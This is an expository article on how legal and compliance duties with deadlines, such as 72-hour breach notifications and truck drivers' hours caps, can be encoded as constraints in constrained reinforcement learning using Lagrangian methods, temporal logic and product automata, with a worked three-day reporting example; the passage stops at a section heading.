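# Encoding long-horizon legal and compliance duties in constrained reinforcement learning

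## Constrained Markov decision processes and per-step penalties

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more of a numerical reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds limits that the program has to respect while it pursues the reward. To make such a program comply with the law, its designers have to write legal duties as limits, which is awkward when a duty extends over days or years.

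A firm might have to report an incident to a regulator within three days. Deadlines of about this length are common. Article 33 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives an organisation 72 hours, "where feasible", after it becomes aware of a personal data breach. New York's RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, gives developers of frontier AI models 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers of digital products have since 11 September 2026 had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe security incident and a full notification within 72 hours. These deadlines can change. In October 2026 the Council of the European Union agreed a negotiating position that would extend the data-protection deadline to 96 hours, according to *Digital Rulebook*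 (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, but this is not yet law.

Suppose an inspector may look at only one day. The firm may lawfully file nothing on day 1 or day 2. If it files nothing on day 3, it has violated its duty by midnight unless it filed the report earlier. The inspector cannot tell whether the firm has violated its duty, because its conduct on day 3 is the same in both cases. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025), a paper on robots that must reach goals in order, makes the general point that requirements about time refer to whole trajectories, while standard reinforcement learning assumes rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

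### States, actions and rewards

That assumption comes from the Markov decision process (MDP), the model behind most reinforcement learning. At each step, the environment is in some state *s* and the agent chooses an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent also receives a reward *r*(*s*,*a*), a number that also depends only on them. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A run is one complete sequence of states and actions, which either ends with the episode or continues forever.

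A policy's score is its expected total reward, the average over all the runs it might produce:

R(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its original value. A γ below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run never ends. When every run stops after a few steps, the sum is finite anyway, so the modeller can set γ = 1, which means no discounting.

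A learner in an MDP will already give up reward now for more reward later. The *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* introduces the model by observing that a decision has both immediate and future effects, so the choice with the largest immediate profit may turn out badly. But each reward has to be computed from a single state and a single action, which makes a three-day deadline hard to encode.

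### Adding a cost and a limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) attaches a further number to each step, a cost *c*(*s*,*a*), and sets a limit *d* on its total. Writing C(π) for the expected total cost, which the modeller sums and averages in the same way as the reward, the problem becomes:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

When there are several costs, each has its own limit. The standard treatment is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which covers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, that optimises one of them subject to inequality constraints on the others. Current papers still use Altman's definition, including *SHAPO* (2026), on safe exploration. Some papers put a lower bound on a second reward instead of an upper bound on a cost, but a change of sign converts one into the other.

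The cost can measure a quantity that accumulates, such as fuel or pollution, or it can mark an event, which is more useful for legal duties. Suppose the cost is 1 at the moment of a breach and 0 otherwise, and a breach can happen at most once in a run. Without discounting, the expected total cost equals the probability of a breach, so a limit of 0.02 means that at most 2% of runs may contain one. This equality fails with discounting. If γ = 0.9, a breach at the third step adds only 0.81 to the total, so the same limit would allow a breach at that step with a probability of almost 2.5%.

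Rich Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that maximising the expected sum of one reward signal captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory of CMDPs, questions this hypothesis by asking whether a designer could fold the constraints into a single reward instead of keeping them separate. In practice, designers try this in two ways, and the formulas look nearly the same.

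### The Lagrange multiplier and the fixed weight

One way is the Lagrangian, a device from constrained optimisation. It replaces the constrained problem by

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ ( C(π) − d )

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a number that cannot fall below zero. It works as a price: λ is the amount of reward that one unit of cost is worth. While λ stays put, the term λ*d* is a constant, and what remains is an ordinary MDP with the combined reward *r* − λ*c* at each step. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses exactly this reduction, which lets the learner fall back on methods built for unconstrained problems.

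Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the multiplier tends to rise when the policy violates the constraint and to fall when it does not. The usual update adds a step size times the excess of measured cost over the limit. Suppose the limit is 2%, the step size is 10, and the latest batch of training runs shows breaches in 5% of cases. Then λ rises by 10 × 0.03 = 0.3. If the next batch shows breaches in 1% of cases, λ falls by 0.1. If the policy keeps meeting the constraint with room to spare, λ eventually reaches zero and the constraint stops influencing the policy.

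Replacing a hard limit with a penalty weighted by λ works only under some conditions. A common one is the Slater condition, which requires at least one policy that meets the constraint with a margin. The relative speed of the policy and λ updates also matters, and the blog post disagrees with much of the field about which should be faster. Its test problem has one state and two actions. Taking the first action reduces reward by one unit, and the constraint requires the policy to take it at least half the time. The best response is never to take it when λ is below 1 and always to take it when λ is above 1. If the policy adapts quickly and λ slowly, the policy flips between these extremes each time λ drifts past 1 and never settles at one half. In the post's simulation, only the slowly updated variable converged, so the post recommends updating λ faster than the policy. According to the post,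 nearly all the learning papers with two speeds did the opposite, and *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* still does in 2026. A noiseless problem with one state can show that the common arrangement sometimes fails, but it can hardly show how often that happens in large problems, and the post concedes that its own recommendation lacks a complete analysis.

Another drawback of adjusting λ is that each change alters the reward the learner is planning for, and with it the learner's estimate of every state's value. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, attribute weaker theoretical guarantees to this extra variation. They instead keep a running total of the violation in the state, so the penalty for a further violation depends on that total and the reward function never changes.

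The other way to include a constraint in the reward is a per-step penalty. The designer picks a weight *w* before training, and the learner maximises *r*(*s*,*a*) − *w* *p*(*s*,*a*), where the penalty *p* depends only on the current state and action. The designer learns how many violations that weight allows only after training, whereas a multiplier method starts from a limit the designer sets and adjusts the weight during training.

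*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) compares a fixed penalty with a Lagrangian one for controlling heating, ventilation and air conditioning. In both versions, the reward subtracts two running costs, each with weight 0.2, and a measure of failure to meet the service requirement, with weight 0.6λ. In the fixed-penalty version, λ is always 1. In the Lagrangian version, λ rises when the average violation during a round of training exceeds a threshold and falls when the average is below it, within set bounds. The paper cautions that the multiplier constrains the average violation but not each step, which matters for legal uses.

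The designer must choose *w*. A *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), which covers chemical plants and similar systems, warns that suitable coefficients can be hard to find and that penalties do not guarantee strict satisfaction of the constraint. Trying many weights can help. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does this after training, setting λ by hand to a range of values and recording the reward and cost that each produces.

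"Penalty" has a different sense in optimisation theory. *CSPO* (2026) describes methods that penalise the policy for the amount by which its expected total cost exceeds the limit, and apply no penalty while the limit holds. This penalty depends on the total, so it is not a per-step penalty. It also needs a well-chosen coefficient. With a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, the penalised problem typically matches the constrained one exactly only as the coefficient grows without bound. Some penalties with a kink at the limit can match it at a finite coefficient under further conditions. Very large coefficients make training noisier and can make the policy overcautious.

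For the three-day report, a per-step penalty might subtract *w* from the reward for every day without a filing. The section on where per-step penalties fail covers whether any value of *w* can make this penalty a substitute for the deadline.

### The current state or the whole history

A policy can depend on the current state alone or on the whole history. Suppose the state records only the firm's pending work. A policy that depends only on this state must treat day 3 the same way whether or not the firm filed a report on day 2. A policy that depends on the history can file on day 3 if the firm did not file on day 2, and otherwise continue working.

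In a CMDP as defined above, a policy does not need to use the history. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* credits the argument for this to Altman's book. The argument starts from the average number of times any given policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted in the same way as rewards. If the policy visits a certain state 10 times and files a report on 3 of those visits, a new policy can file with probability 0.3 whenever it is in that state. Doing this for every state gives a memoryless policy with the same counts. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of the counts, so they also stay the same. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes Under Constraints*, show that memoryless policies also suffice without discounting, under some technical conditions.

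The argument requires the cost to depend only on the current state and action. If the state doesn't record whether a report has been submitted, the cost of missing its deadline also depends on earlier steps. The usual remedy is to add that record to the state, which gives the product MDP constructed in the section on automata, clocks and counters.

The memoryless policy may have to choose actions at random, as the 0.3 above suggests, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. The blog post gives an example with two positions, left and right, in which only the first step counts. An agent on the right earns 1 on both the main reward and a second reward. An agent on the left earns nothing by staying, and by moving right it gains 1 on the main reward and loses 1 on the second. The constraint requires the expected second reward to be at least zero. If the agent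 starts on the left with probability 3/4, always moving breaks the constraint, and never moving earns an expected main reward of 0.25. Moving with probability 1/3 meets the constraint exactly and earns 0.5. The best probability of moving also depends on where the agent is likely to start, which is never the case in an unconstrained MDP.

The amount of randomisation needed is modest. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, if any policy satisfies them, some optimal memoryless policy needs at most M more actions than one without randomisation. Even so, a firm may find it hard to explain to a regulator that a random choice decided how it handled a case. The blog post raises a similar concern about accountability when websites and self-driving cars randomise. But if randomisation is ruled out, checking whether any memoryless policy satisfies the constraints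 is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently on all large problems.

### A working example

We can now model the reporting duty as a small CMDP. An incident occurs at the start of day 1, and a report is due by the end of day 3. Each day, the agent either does the firm's ordinary work or tries to file the report. An attempt takes the whole day, so the firm loses that day's ordinary work, which is worth 3 on day 1 and 1 on each of days 2 and 3. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of earlier attempts; one might fail because the regulator's website rejected the form. After a success, the agent returns to ordinary work. If no attempt has succeeded by the end of day 3, the firm has breached the duty.

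The example leaves out much of what real statutes contain, such as the qualification "where feasible" and time limits that often start when the firm learns of the incident.

The reward is the value of the work done, at most 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so maximising expected reward means minimising the expected work lost. The cost is 1 at a breach and 0 otherwise. There is no discounting, so the expected total cost is the probability of breach. The limit *d* is 0.02.

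The agent has four simple plans. It can start filing on day 1, day 2 or day 3 and try again each day until it succeeds or time runs out, or it can never file. An agent that starts on day 1 always loses 3. It loses another 1 if the first attempt fails (probability 0.2) and another 1 if the second also fails (probability 0.04), so its average loss is 3.24. It breaches the duty only if all three attempts fail, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. An agent that starts on day 2 loses 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 on average and breaches the duty with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. An agent that starts on day 3 has only one attempt, so it loses 1 and breaches the duty with probability 0.2.

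| Plan | Expected work lost | Probability of breach |
|---|---|---|
| Start filing on day 1 | 3.24 | 0.8% |
| Start filing on day 2 | 1.2 | 4% |
| Start filing on day 3 | 1 | 20% |
| Never file | 0 | 100% |

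## How legal duties extend over time

Many laws, like the three-day reporting duty, depend on conduct over a period. Ashton (2021), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, sorts laws into six types by what a reinforcement learner would need in order to obey them. He does not claim the list is complete, and he notes that he is a computer scientist, not a lawyer.

The simplest type of law restricts states, so an inspector can check compliance by looking at a single moment. Examples are a speed limit in towns and a ban on flying drones near an airport. A caused-state law forbids bringing about a state that may also arise in other ways. For instance, the UK's financial regulator prohibits trading algorithms from creating or contributing to disorderly markets, although markets can also become disorderly without them. An action-sequence law restricts conduct whatever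 its result, as with careless driving. A mixed law restricts conduct that leads to a particular state, as with causing death by careless driving. Inchoate offences, such as attempted murder, cover conduct that might have led to a forbidden state, even if it never did. Laws of intent depend on what a person wanted or foresaw. The United States, for example, bans spoofing, which is placing market orders with the intent to cancel them.

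Ashton lists what a formal language must express to describe each type of law. The table restates his list as requirements for the learner, with "no" where he leaves a blank.

| Type of law | Memory of earlier steps | Prediction | Causal model | Account of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State restriction | No | No | No | No |
| Caused state | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | No |
| Action sequence | Yes | No | No | No |
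| Mixed sequence | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | No |
| Inchoate offence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maybe |
| Law of intent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These requirements are for describing the law. An agent that must check an action before taking it needs to make some prediction for almost every type of duty, and Ashton concludes that it must therefore have a model of the environment. The section on planning ahead examines that claim.

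All six types are restrictions, and none is a duty to act by a certain date. The reporting duty fits the list only awkwardly, as a ban on the sequence "no report on day 1, none on day 2, none on day 3". Adding a record to the state works for such sequences too, although Ashton warns that many laws of this type would make the state space large. The designer must describe the sequence exactly before defining the record.

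### Operators for time

Linear temporal logic provides such descriptions. At each step of a run, some basic statements are true and others are false, such as "an incident occurs" or "the firm files a report". The logic joins them with the usual symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and adds operators that refer to later steps. The version for runs that end, LTLf, has these operators, where φ and ψ stand for any statements:

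- ○φ, "next φ": there is a next step, and φ is true there.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ": ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.
- ◇φ, "eventually φ": φ is true now or at some later step of the run.
- □φ, "always φ": φ is true now and at every later step of the run.
- φ R ψ, "φ releases ψ": ψ is true up to and including the first step at which φ is true. If φ is never true, ψ stays true to the end of the run.

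"Next" is enough to write the three-day deadline. Let *i* mean that the incident occurs and *f* that the firm succeeds in filing. The duty is then

□( *i* → ( *f* ∨ ○*f* ∨ ○○*f* ) )

In words, whenever an incident occurs, the firm files that day, the next day or the day after. Listing every alternative becomes unwieldy for longer deadlines. With steps of one hour, a 72-hour deadline needs 72 alternatives, the last with 71 "nexts" in a row. Metric temporal logic avoids the repetition by attaching a time limit to the operator, as in "eventually, within 72 hours". *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) describes how Maierhofer and colleagues used it to formalise the traffic rules for German interstates. Another solution is to treat "the deadline has arrived" as a basic statement, which also covers deadlines with no fixed length, such as "before sunset".

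### Punctual, maintenance and achievement duties

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) takes this second route. In its formulas, β is the trigger, α is what the duty requires and δ is the deadline. The paper distinguishes three kinds of duty, following earlier work by Governatori and co-authors.

| Duty | Compliance | Breach |
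|---|---|---|
| Punctual | □(β → α) | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance | □(β → (δ R α)) | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| Achievement | □(β → (α R ¬δ)) | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

Each breach formula is the negation of the compliance formula beside it.

A punctual duty requires α to be true at every step where β is true, and any step where β is true but α is not is a breach. For example, 49 CFR 392.82, a US federal rule for commercial drivers, prohibits using a hand-held mobile phone while driving. Here β is "the driver is driving" and α is "the driver is not using a hand-held phone". A penalty computed from the current state and action can encode this duty.

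In a maintenance duty, the condition α must stay true from the trigger until the deadline δ. The agent breaches the duty if α is false at the trigger step or at any later step before δ. Under 49 CFR 395.8(k), for example, a trucking company must keep each driver's record of duty status for at least six months after receiving it. The trigger is the receipt of the record, α is "the company still has the record", and δ is "six months have passed".

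An achievement duty requires α at least once before the deadline. In its compliance formula, α is now on the other side of the release operator, which means that whenever the trigger occurs, the deadline does not arrive until after α has happened. The breach formula is true when the trigger occurs and α stays false until the deadline arrives. The 72-hour notification duty in the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR) and the three-day report are both achievement duties.

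Neufeld and colleagues tested an achievement duty in a small game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market across the map. After being at home, the merchant had to reach the market before sundown or receive a penalty of 50. After 5,000 training episodes, the agent took a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time. This shows that a learner can give up earlier rewards to meet a deadline written in this way, but a test on one hand-built map cannot show how well the method would work for a body of regulation.

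Neufeld and colleagues attached the penalty to the breach formula because a compliance formula is also true when the trigger has never occurred. An agent rewarded at every compliant step can therefore earn more by making the run last longer, and in their experiments such agents got stuck in cycles. The researchers also accept that these formulas identify compliant runs but do not express obligation itself, a dispute covered in the section on breach and exceptions.

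### Where the formulas and the law can part

The definitions settle several borderline cases, sometimes in ways a lawyer would not expect.

The achievement formula requires ¬δ to be true up to and including the step at which α first happens, so filing at the step when δ becomes true counts as a breach. The statement δ must therefore mean "time is up" and must not yet be true on the last permitted day. For the three-day report, δ should first be true at a fourth step, after day 3 has ended.

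A modeller who sets δ to true on day 3 makes an off-by-one error that shortens the deadline by a day. An agent that starts filing on day 1 then has two useful attempts instead of three, and its probability of breach rises from 0.8% to 4%. No plan can do better, so none meets the 2% limit. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) avoid this error in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, where their rule for an invoice payable within 30 days checks for a violation on day 31.

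In a maintenance duty, by contrast, α must still be true at the step when the deadline δ arrives. A company that deletes a record at the first step at which six months have passed is therefore in breach under the formula. Complying requires one extra step of storage, which matters much less than losing a day to file a report.

Now suppose that the deadline never arrives. A merchant's game might end before sundown, or a designer might cut every training episode after a fixed number of steps. The achievement formula is then true even if α never happened, because δ never became true. In the working example, an episode that stops at the end of day 3 never reaches the step at which time is up, so the formula would never register a breach. The designer has to add that fourth step or use a stricter formula:

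□( β → ( ¬δ U (α ∧ ¬δ) ) )

This requires α to happen during the run and before the deadline. An incident on the last day of an episode therefore counts as a breach, even though the firm still had two days to report it. Making episodes long enough to include every deadline avoids this problem. If the run contains no deadline for a maintenance duty, the duty continues to the end of the run.

The formulas also mishandle duties fulfilled before the trigger. They depend on α only from the trigger onwards, so a customer who pays in advance and then receives the invoice would have to pay again. One remedy is to let α describe a lasting state, such as "the customer has paid this invoice", instead of the act of paying, so that α is already true when the invoice arrives. The state must refer to a specific invoice, because otherwise an old payment would discharge every future bill.

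Some duties have a deadline but no start time. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) gives each duty a start time and a deadline, either of which, but not both, can be undefined. In its hospital example, a patient must sign a discharge form before her scheduled stay ends, and this duty's start time is set to minus infinity. A doctor's duty to sign the patient's diagnosis report within 12 hours starts when her stay actually ends.

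The same kind of incident can also happen twice, for example on day 1 and day 3. With a single δ, the first incident's deadline also applies to the second, leaving only one day to report it. With a single *f*, one report on day 3 discharges both duties, even if the law requires two reports. Each incident therefore needs its own deadline and record of filing. Watt, Goodenough and Wong (2023), in *Deontics and Time in Contracts*, build this into L4, a programming language for legal texts. When an event triggers a rule, the program creates a new active copy of the rule with its own timer, which counts down by one each day.

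Finally, a duty may persist after its deadline. Governatori and colleagues contrast a payment, which the customer still owes when it is late, with a wedding cake, which is no longer useful after the party. In both cases, the achievement formula is breached at the deadline and requires nothing afterwards. The GDPR's notification duty resembles the payment, since Article 33 requires a firm that notifies after 72 hours to give reasons for the delay. A designer can express this with a second formula, □(β → ◇α), which requires the firm to notify at some point. Notifying late breaches only the first formula, while never notifying breaches both. If each formula has its own cost, the learner has a reason to notify late rather than never. Legislators often also attach a new duty to the breach, such as paying a fine. The section on breach covers these contrary-to-duty duties.

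Governatori and colleagues classify deadlines by four features: whether the rule concerns achieving or maintaining something, whether it imposes an obligation or gives a permission, whether it persists after the deadline, and whether it carries an explicit sanction. They consider only nine of the sixteen possible combinations meaningful. One they exclude is a maintenance duty that persists after its deadline, which is a contradiction because the deadline is by definition when the duty ends.

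### Caps and duties with no end date

The three kinds of formula do not directly cover a limit on a running total. Under 49 CFR 395.3, a truck driver may not drive after 60 hours on duty in any seven consecutive days. The limit is 70 hours in eight days if the company operates trucks every day of the week. A driver who has reached the limit may still load a truck.

At first sight, this is just a punctual duty. If *h* is the number of on-duty hours in the current seven-day period, the formula is

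□( *h* ≥ 60 → ¬*drive* )

But the logic treats "*h* ≥ 60" as a basic statement that is true or false, so another part of the system has to add up the hours. The system has to store each day's hours separately, because the total alone is not enough to keep *h* up to date. For example, a driver who has worked 10 hours a day for six days has reached 60 and may not drive on day 7. If she takes that day off, the hours from day 1 drop out of the period on day 8 and she has 10 hours available again. The system also has to detect long breaks, because the rule allows a driver to start a new seven-day count after at least 34 consecutive hours off duty.

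The limit on total cost in a constrained MDP cannot replace this calculation. Suppose a driver is on duty for 12 hours a day for a week and then takes a week off. Her total is 84 hours, well below the 120 that two weeks at the limit would allow. But she reaches 60 hours at the end of day 5, so any driving on days 6 and 7 is unlawful.

Governatori and colleagues include a simpler cap, under which a bank account may be overdrawn for at most 30 consecutive days. A single count of overdrawn days is enough to track this, because the count returns to zero as soon as the balance is positive. They classify the rule as a permission that expires, after which a negative balance is a violation and the customer owes interest.

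Other duties never end. Article 54 of the GDPR binds the staff of data-protection authorities to professional secrecy both during and after their term of office. This is a maintenance duty without a deadline:

□( β → □α )

Once a person has joined the authority, she must keep its secrets at every later step. She can breach this duty at any step but can never finish complying with it. By contrast, no single step establishes a breach of an achievement duty without a deadline, □(β → ◇α), because the agent can still perform the act as long as the run continues. A firm required to report "eventually" could postpone the report every day without ever being in violation. The section on duties with no end date discusses runs that never end.

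### From legal text to triggers and deadlines

Someone has to turn the words of a statute into β, α and δ before learning can start. According to *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Maierhofer and colleagues did this for traffic rules in four stages. They extracted the rules, made them concrete, defined the basic statements and then assembled the formulas. Most of the legal judgement goes into the first three stages.

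The designer must choose what triggers a duty. The GDPR refers to awareness of a personal data breach, whereas an agent's environment might contain facts such as "an employee has reported a stolen laptop". To connect the two, the designer needs constitutive norms, which *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) defines as norms of the form "in context *c*, A counts as B". The theft counts as a personal data breach when the laptop held customer files, but in another context it is only a loss of property. A labelling function then assigns to each state the basic statements that are true in it.

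Mistakes at this stage are common, at least when software reads the documents. In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) built a system that extracts dates from legal documents, records which date depends on which, and leaves the arithmetic to ordinary code. They ran a rule-based version and a language-model version on 41 contracts and checked every dependency from which the code could calculate a date. Only one of nine from the rule-based version and three of ten from the language-model version were correct. Most errors came from choosing the wrong event as the start of a period, and almost none came from the arithmetic. The language model's three correct results all came from sentences that named the starting event explicitly.

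The system did better on judgments of the UK Employment Appeal Tribunal. Given verified facts, the code reproduced six of seven rulings on whether a claim was in time. Zhyrko and colleagues then moved the date of dismissal in these cases to create 427 variants and had the system extract the facts itself. On the variants that both the system and a language model answering directly were able to answer, the system was right 90.2% of the time and the model 61.2%. However, the system declined to answer a third of the variants, and if these count as errors its score falls to 60.4%, slightly below the model's 64.6%. Seven rulings are a small base, and newer models may extract facts more accurately than those in the study. Still, declining has an advantage over guessing when the system is used to train an agent, because an agent given the wrong trigger will learn to meet the wrong deadline, and its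 training results will show no breaches.

The translator must also decide how to count time. In the tribunal cases, claimants had three months "beginning with" the relevant date, which under the UK convention means three calendar months less one day. For a dismissal on 10 March, the last day to claim was 9 June. The clock also stopped while the parties attempted conciliation through a public body, and claimants had at least one month to claim after conciliation ended. So a designer cannot always calculate δ in advance, because it can depend on events after the trigger.

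L4 distinguishes "WITHIN 5 DAY", which allows an act on any of the next five days, from "ON 5 DAY", which allows it only on the fifth. The loan agreement that Watt and colleagues encoded needed "ON" because it did not permit early repayment. If a translator read "on" as "within", early repayment would count as compliance instead of a breach.

The length of a model's time step can introduce errors. If a firm becomes aware of a data breach at 3 p.m. on Monday, its 72 hours end at 3 p.m. on Thursday. A model with one step per day must either allow a late notification on Thursday evening or forbid a lawful one on Thursday morning. Hourly steps reduce this error to less than an hour but require 24 times as many steps. For the truck drivers' cap, each company chooses when its 24-hour day begins, so two companies may divide the same shifts differently.

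Finally, the designer must settle which facts the agent can observe. Ashton warns that a learner may perceive continuous measurements while the law refers to high-level concepts, and that a mapping between the two may not be available. Some facts are missing altogether. If the incident itself triggers the deadline and the firm discovers it only on day 3, the agent has one day left, and no policy could have used the first two. Making awareness the trigger solves this problem and follows the GDPR more closely, but the state must then record what the firm knows as well as what has happened. The truck drivers' cap poses a similar difficulty because it counts a driver's hours for all the companies that use her services. An agent that plans shifts for one company cannot determine whether she may drive tomorrow without data on her hours for the others.

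## Recording a duty in the state: automata, clocks and counters

To handle duties that depend on earlier steps, the designer adds a small memory to the state. Each state of the resulting product MDP is a pair (*s*, *q*), where *s* is the environment's state and *q* is the memory's record of the duty. A breach then becomes an ordinary CMDP cost. Adding the memory makes the set of states larger, and for some duties it becomes enormous.

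### Building the product MDP

The designer begins with the labelling function. The reporting duty needs only two basic statements, *i* for an incident and *f* for a successful filing. Because an attempt to file can fail at random, the label has to depend on the next state as well as the action.

Next, the designer translates the formula into an automaton. One method is to work out, after each step, what the agent still has to do. Once the incident has occurred, the duty is *f* ∨ ○*f* ∨ ○○*f*. If a filing succeeds on day 1, nothing remains. Otherwise the first alternative drops out and the other two move a day closer, leaving *f* ∨ ○*f*. A second day without success leaves *f*, and a third leaves a formula that nothing can satisfy. Each distinct remainder becomes a state of the automaton. Software translates longer formulas. Manganaris and colleagues, for example, use a library called SPOT.

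The working example needs six memory states:

| Memory state | Next state if a filing succeeds | Next state if the day ends without success |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Three days left | Filed | Two days left |
| Two days left | Filed | One day left |
| One day left | Filed | Breached |
| Filed | Filed | Filed |
| Breached | Breached | Breached |

The incident at the start of day 1 moves the automaton from "no duty" to "three days left". The example has only one incident, so "filed" is final. If incidents could recur, a successful filing would return the automaton to "no duty".

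The designer then joins the automaton to the environment. Write *L* for the labelling function and δ for the table above, so that δ(*q*, *l*) is the memory state that follows *q* when the label is *l*. The product MDP moves as follows:

P( (*s*′, *q*′) | (*s*, *q*), *a* ) = P( *s*′ | *s*, *a* ) if *q*′ = δ( *q*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) ), and 0 otherwise

The environment behaves exactly as before, and the automaton follows along without influencing it.

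Finally, the designer attaches a cost of 1 to the move from "one day left" to "breached". A CMDP cost depends on the current state and action, so the designer uses the expected cost of each action. With one day left, an attempt to file has an expected cost of 0.2, because it fails with that probability, and ordinary work has a cost of 1. In every other memory state, both actions have a cost of 0. The expected total is then the probability of a breach, as the working example requires. If the designer attached the cost to the state "breached" instead, it would be added again on every later day, and a limit of 0.02 would no longer mean that at most 2% of runs end in a breach.

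### The equivalence theorem

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, showed that a designer loses nothing by making this change. They considered decision processes in which the reward depends on the whole history of states. Suppose that an enlarged MDP meets these conditions:

- Each starting state of the original process corresponds to one starting state of the enlarged MDP.
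- Each possible move in the original process corresponds to exactly one move from each matching enlarged state, with the same probability.
- The reward for any history equals the reward that the enlarged MDP gives in the state it reaches after that history.

Then an optimal policy for the enlarged MDP is also optimal for the original process, even compared with policies that use the entire history. To apply it there, the agent computes the memory state from the history and looks up the action.

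This is because the memory adds no randomness. Anyone who knows the history can compute *q*, so any policy for one process is also a policy for the other and produces the same runs with the same probabilities. The argument applies to any costs or rewards the designer attaches to those runs. Together with the first section's result on memoryless policies, it means that a designer looking for the best policy under a cost limit can restrict the search to policies that depend only on (*s*, *q*), provided the search includes randomised policies.

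The theorem guarantees equivalence, which is weaker than compliance. In the working example, even an agent that files every day from the start has a 0.8% chance of breach, and no amount of memory can lower that. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows *q*. If a firm does not know whether the regulator received its report, the agent has to estimate the memory state. The theorem does not limit the size of the memory either. A designer could satisfy all three conditions by storing the whole history, but a learner would then almost never see the same state twice.

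### What the clock is worth

In the working example, we can calculate the value of each part of the memory. Suppose the agent sees neither the day nor the value of that day's work, and does not know whether it has already filed. It can only try to file with the same probability *p* every day. The probability of no success in three days is (1 − 0.8*p*)³, which must be at most 0.02, so *p* must be at least about 0.91. Because the agent keeps trying to file even after a success, it loses on average 0.91 × 5, or about 4.55, of the 5 units of work.

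If the agent can see whether it has filed, it still needs *p* = 0.91 but stops after a success. Each day passes without success with probability 0.271, so the expected loss is

0.911 × ( 3 + 0.271 + 0.271² ) ≈ 3.05

An agent that can also see the days left does better because it can sometimes skip the attempt on day 1, when trying incurs a larger loss, and try on later days instead. Under its best policy, it tries on day 1 with probability 0.625 and then every day until it succeeds. The probability of breach is (1 − 0.8 × 0.625) × 0.04 = 0.02, and the expected loss is 3 × 0.625 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 2.475.

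| What the agent can see | Best policy within the 2% limit | Expected work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Try each day with probability 0.91, even after filing | 4.55 |
| Whether it has filed | Try each day with probability 0.91 until it succeeds | 3.05 |
| Whether it has filed, and the days left | Try on day 1 with probability 0.625, then every day until it succeeds | 2.475 |

An agent that always starts on day 1 loses 3.24. Without the clock, randomising improves on this by only 0.19. With the clock, the improvement is about 0.77.

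The best policy treats days 2 and 3 alike, so the agent only needs a record of whether day 1 has passed. The training program still needs the full count so that it can assign the cost of a breach when day 3 ends. A designer can therefore sometimes give the policy less memory than the cost calculation requires, but only after working out the best policy.

Experiments also show large gains from this kind of memory. In *TGPO*, Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) trained agents on tasks with time limits, such as reaching one region and then staying in another while avoiding a third. The state included a count of steps, a count of completed subgoals and several flags, including one for each thing to avoid. They removed parts of this memory in the simplest of their five environments, a point moving on a plane, and averaged the results over ten tasks. With the same rewards throughout, agents completed 84.6%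 of tasks with the full memory, 47.5% with only the step count, and 11.4% with no memory. The complete system, which also rewards each completed subgoal, reached 89.0%.

A clock also lets a designer distinguish meeting a deadline from acting as fast as possible. *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, Lu and colleagues, points out that the usual reward for approaching a goal favours the fastest policy, even when a slower one would also meet the deadline. In the working example, an agent rewarded for speed would start filing on day 1 and lose 3.24. Liu and colleagues add to the state the time remaining, a record of earlier rewards and a flag for whether the agent has reached the goal. After the agent arrives, the reward function gradually subtracts the bonuses it gave along the way, so every run that meets the deadline earns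 the same total.

The test task was to move an electric motor to a target position while avoiding a forbidden region. With a deadline of 15 steps, the method succeeded in 86.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for a reward based on a temporal-logic formula and 5.9% for one based on distance. With a deadline of 30 steps, the method succeeded in 100% of cases and the temporal-logic reward in 99.9%. The comparison changes both the reward and the state, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the clock.

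### Timed reward machines

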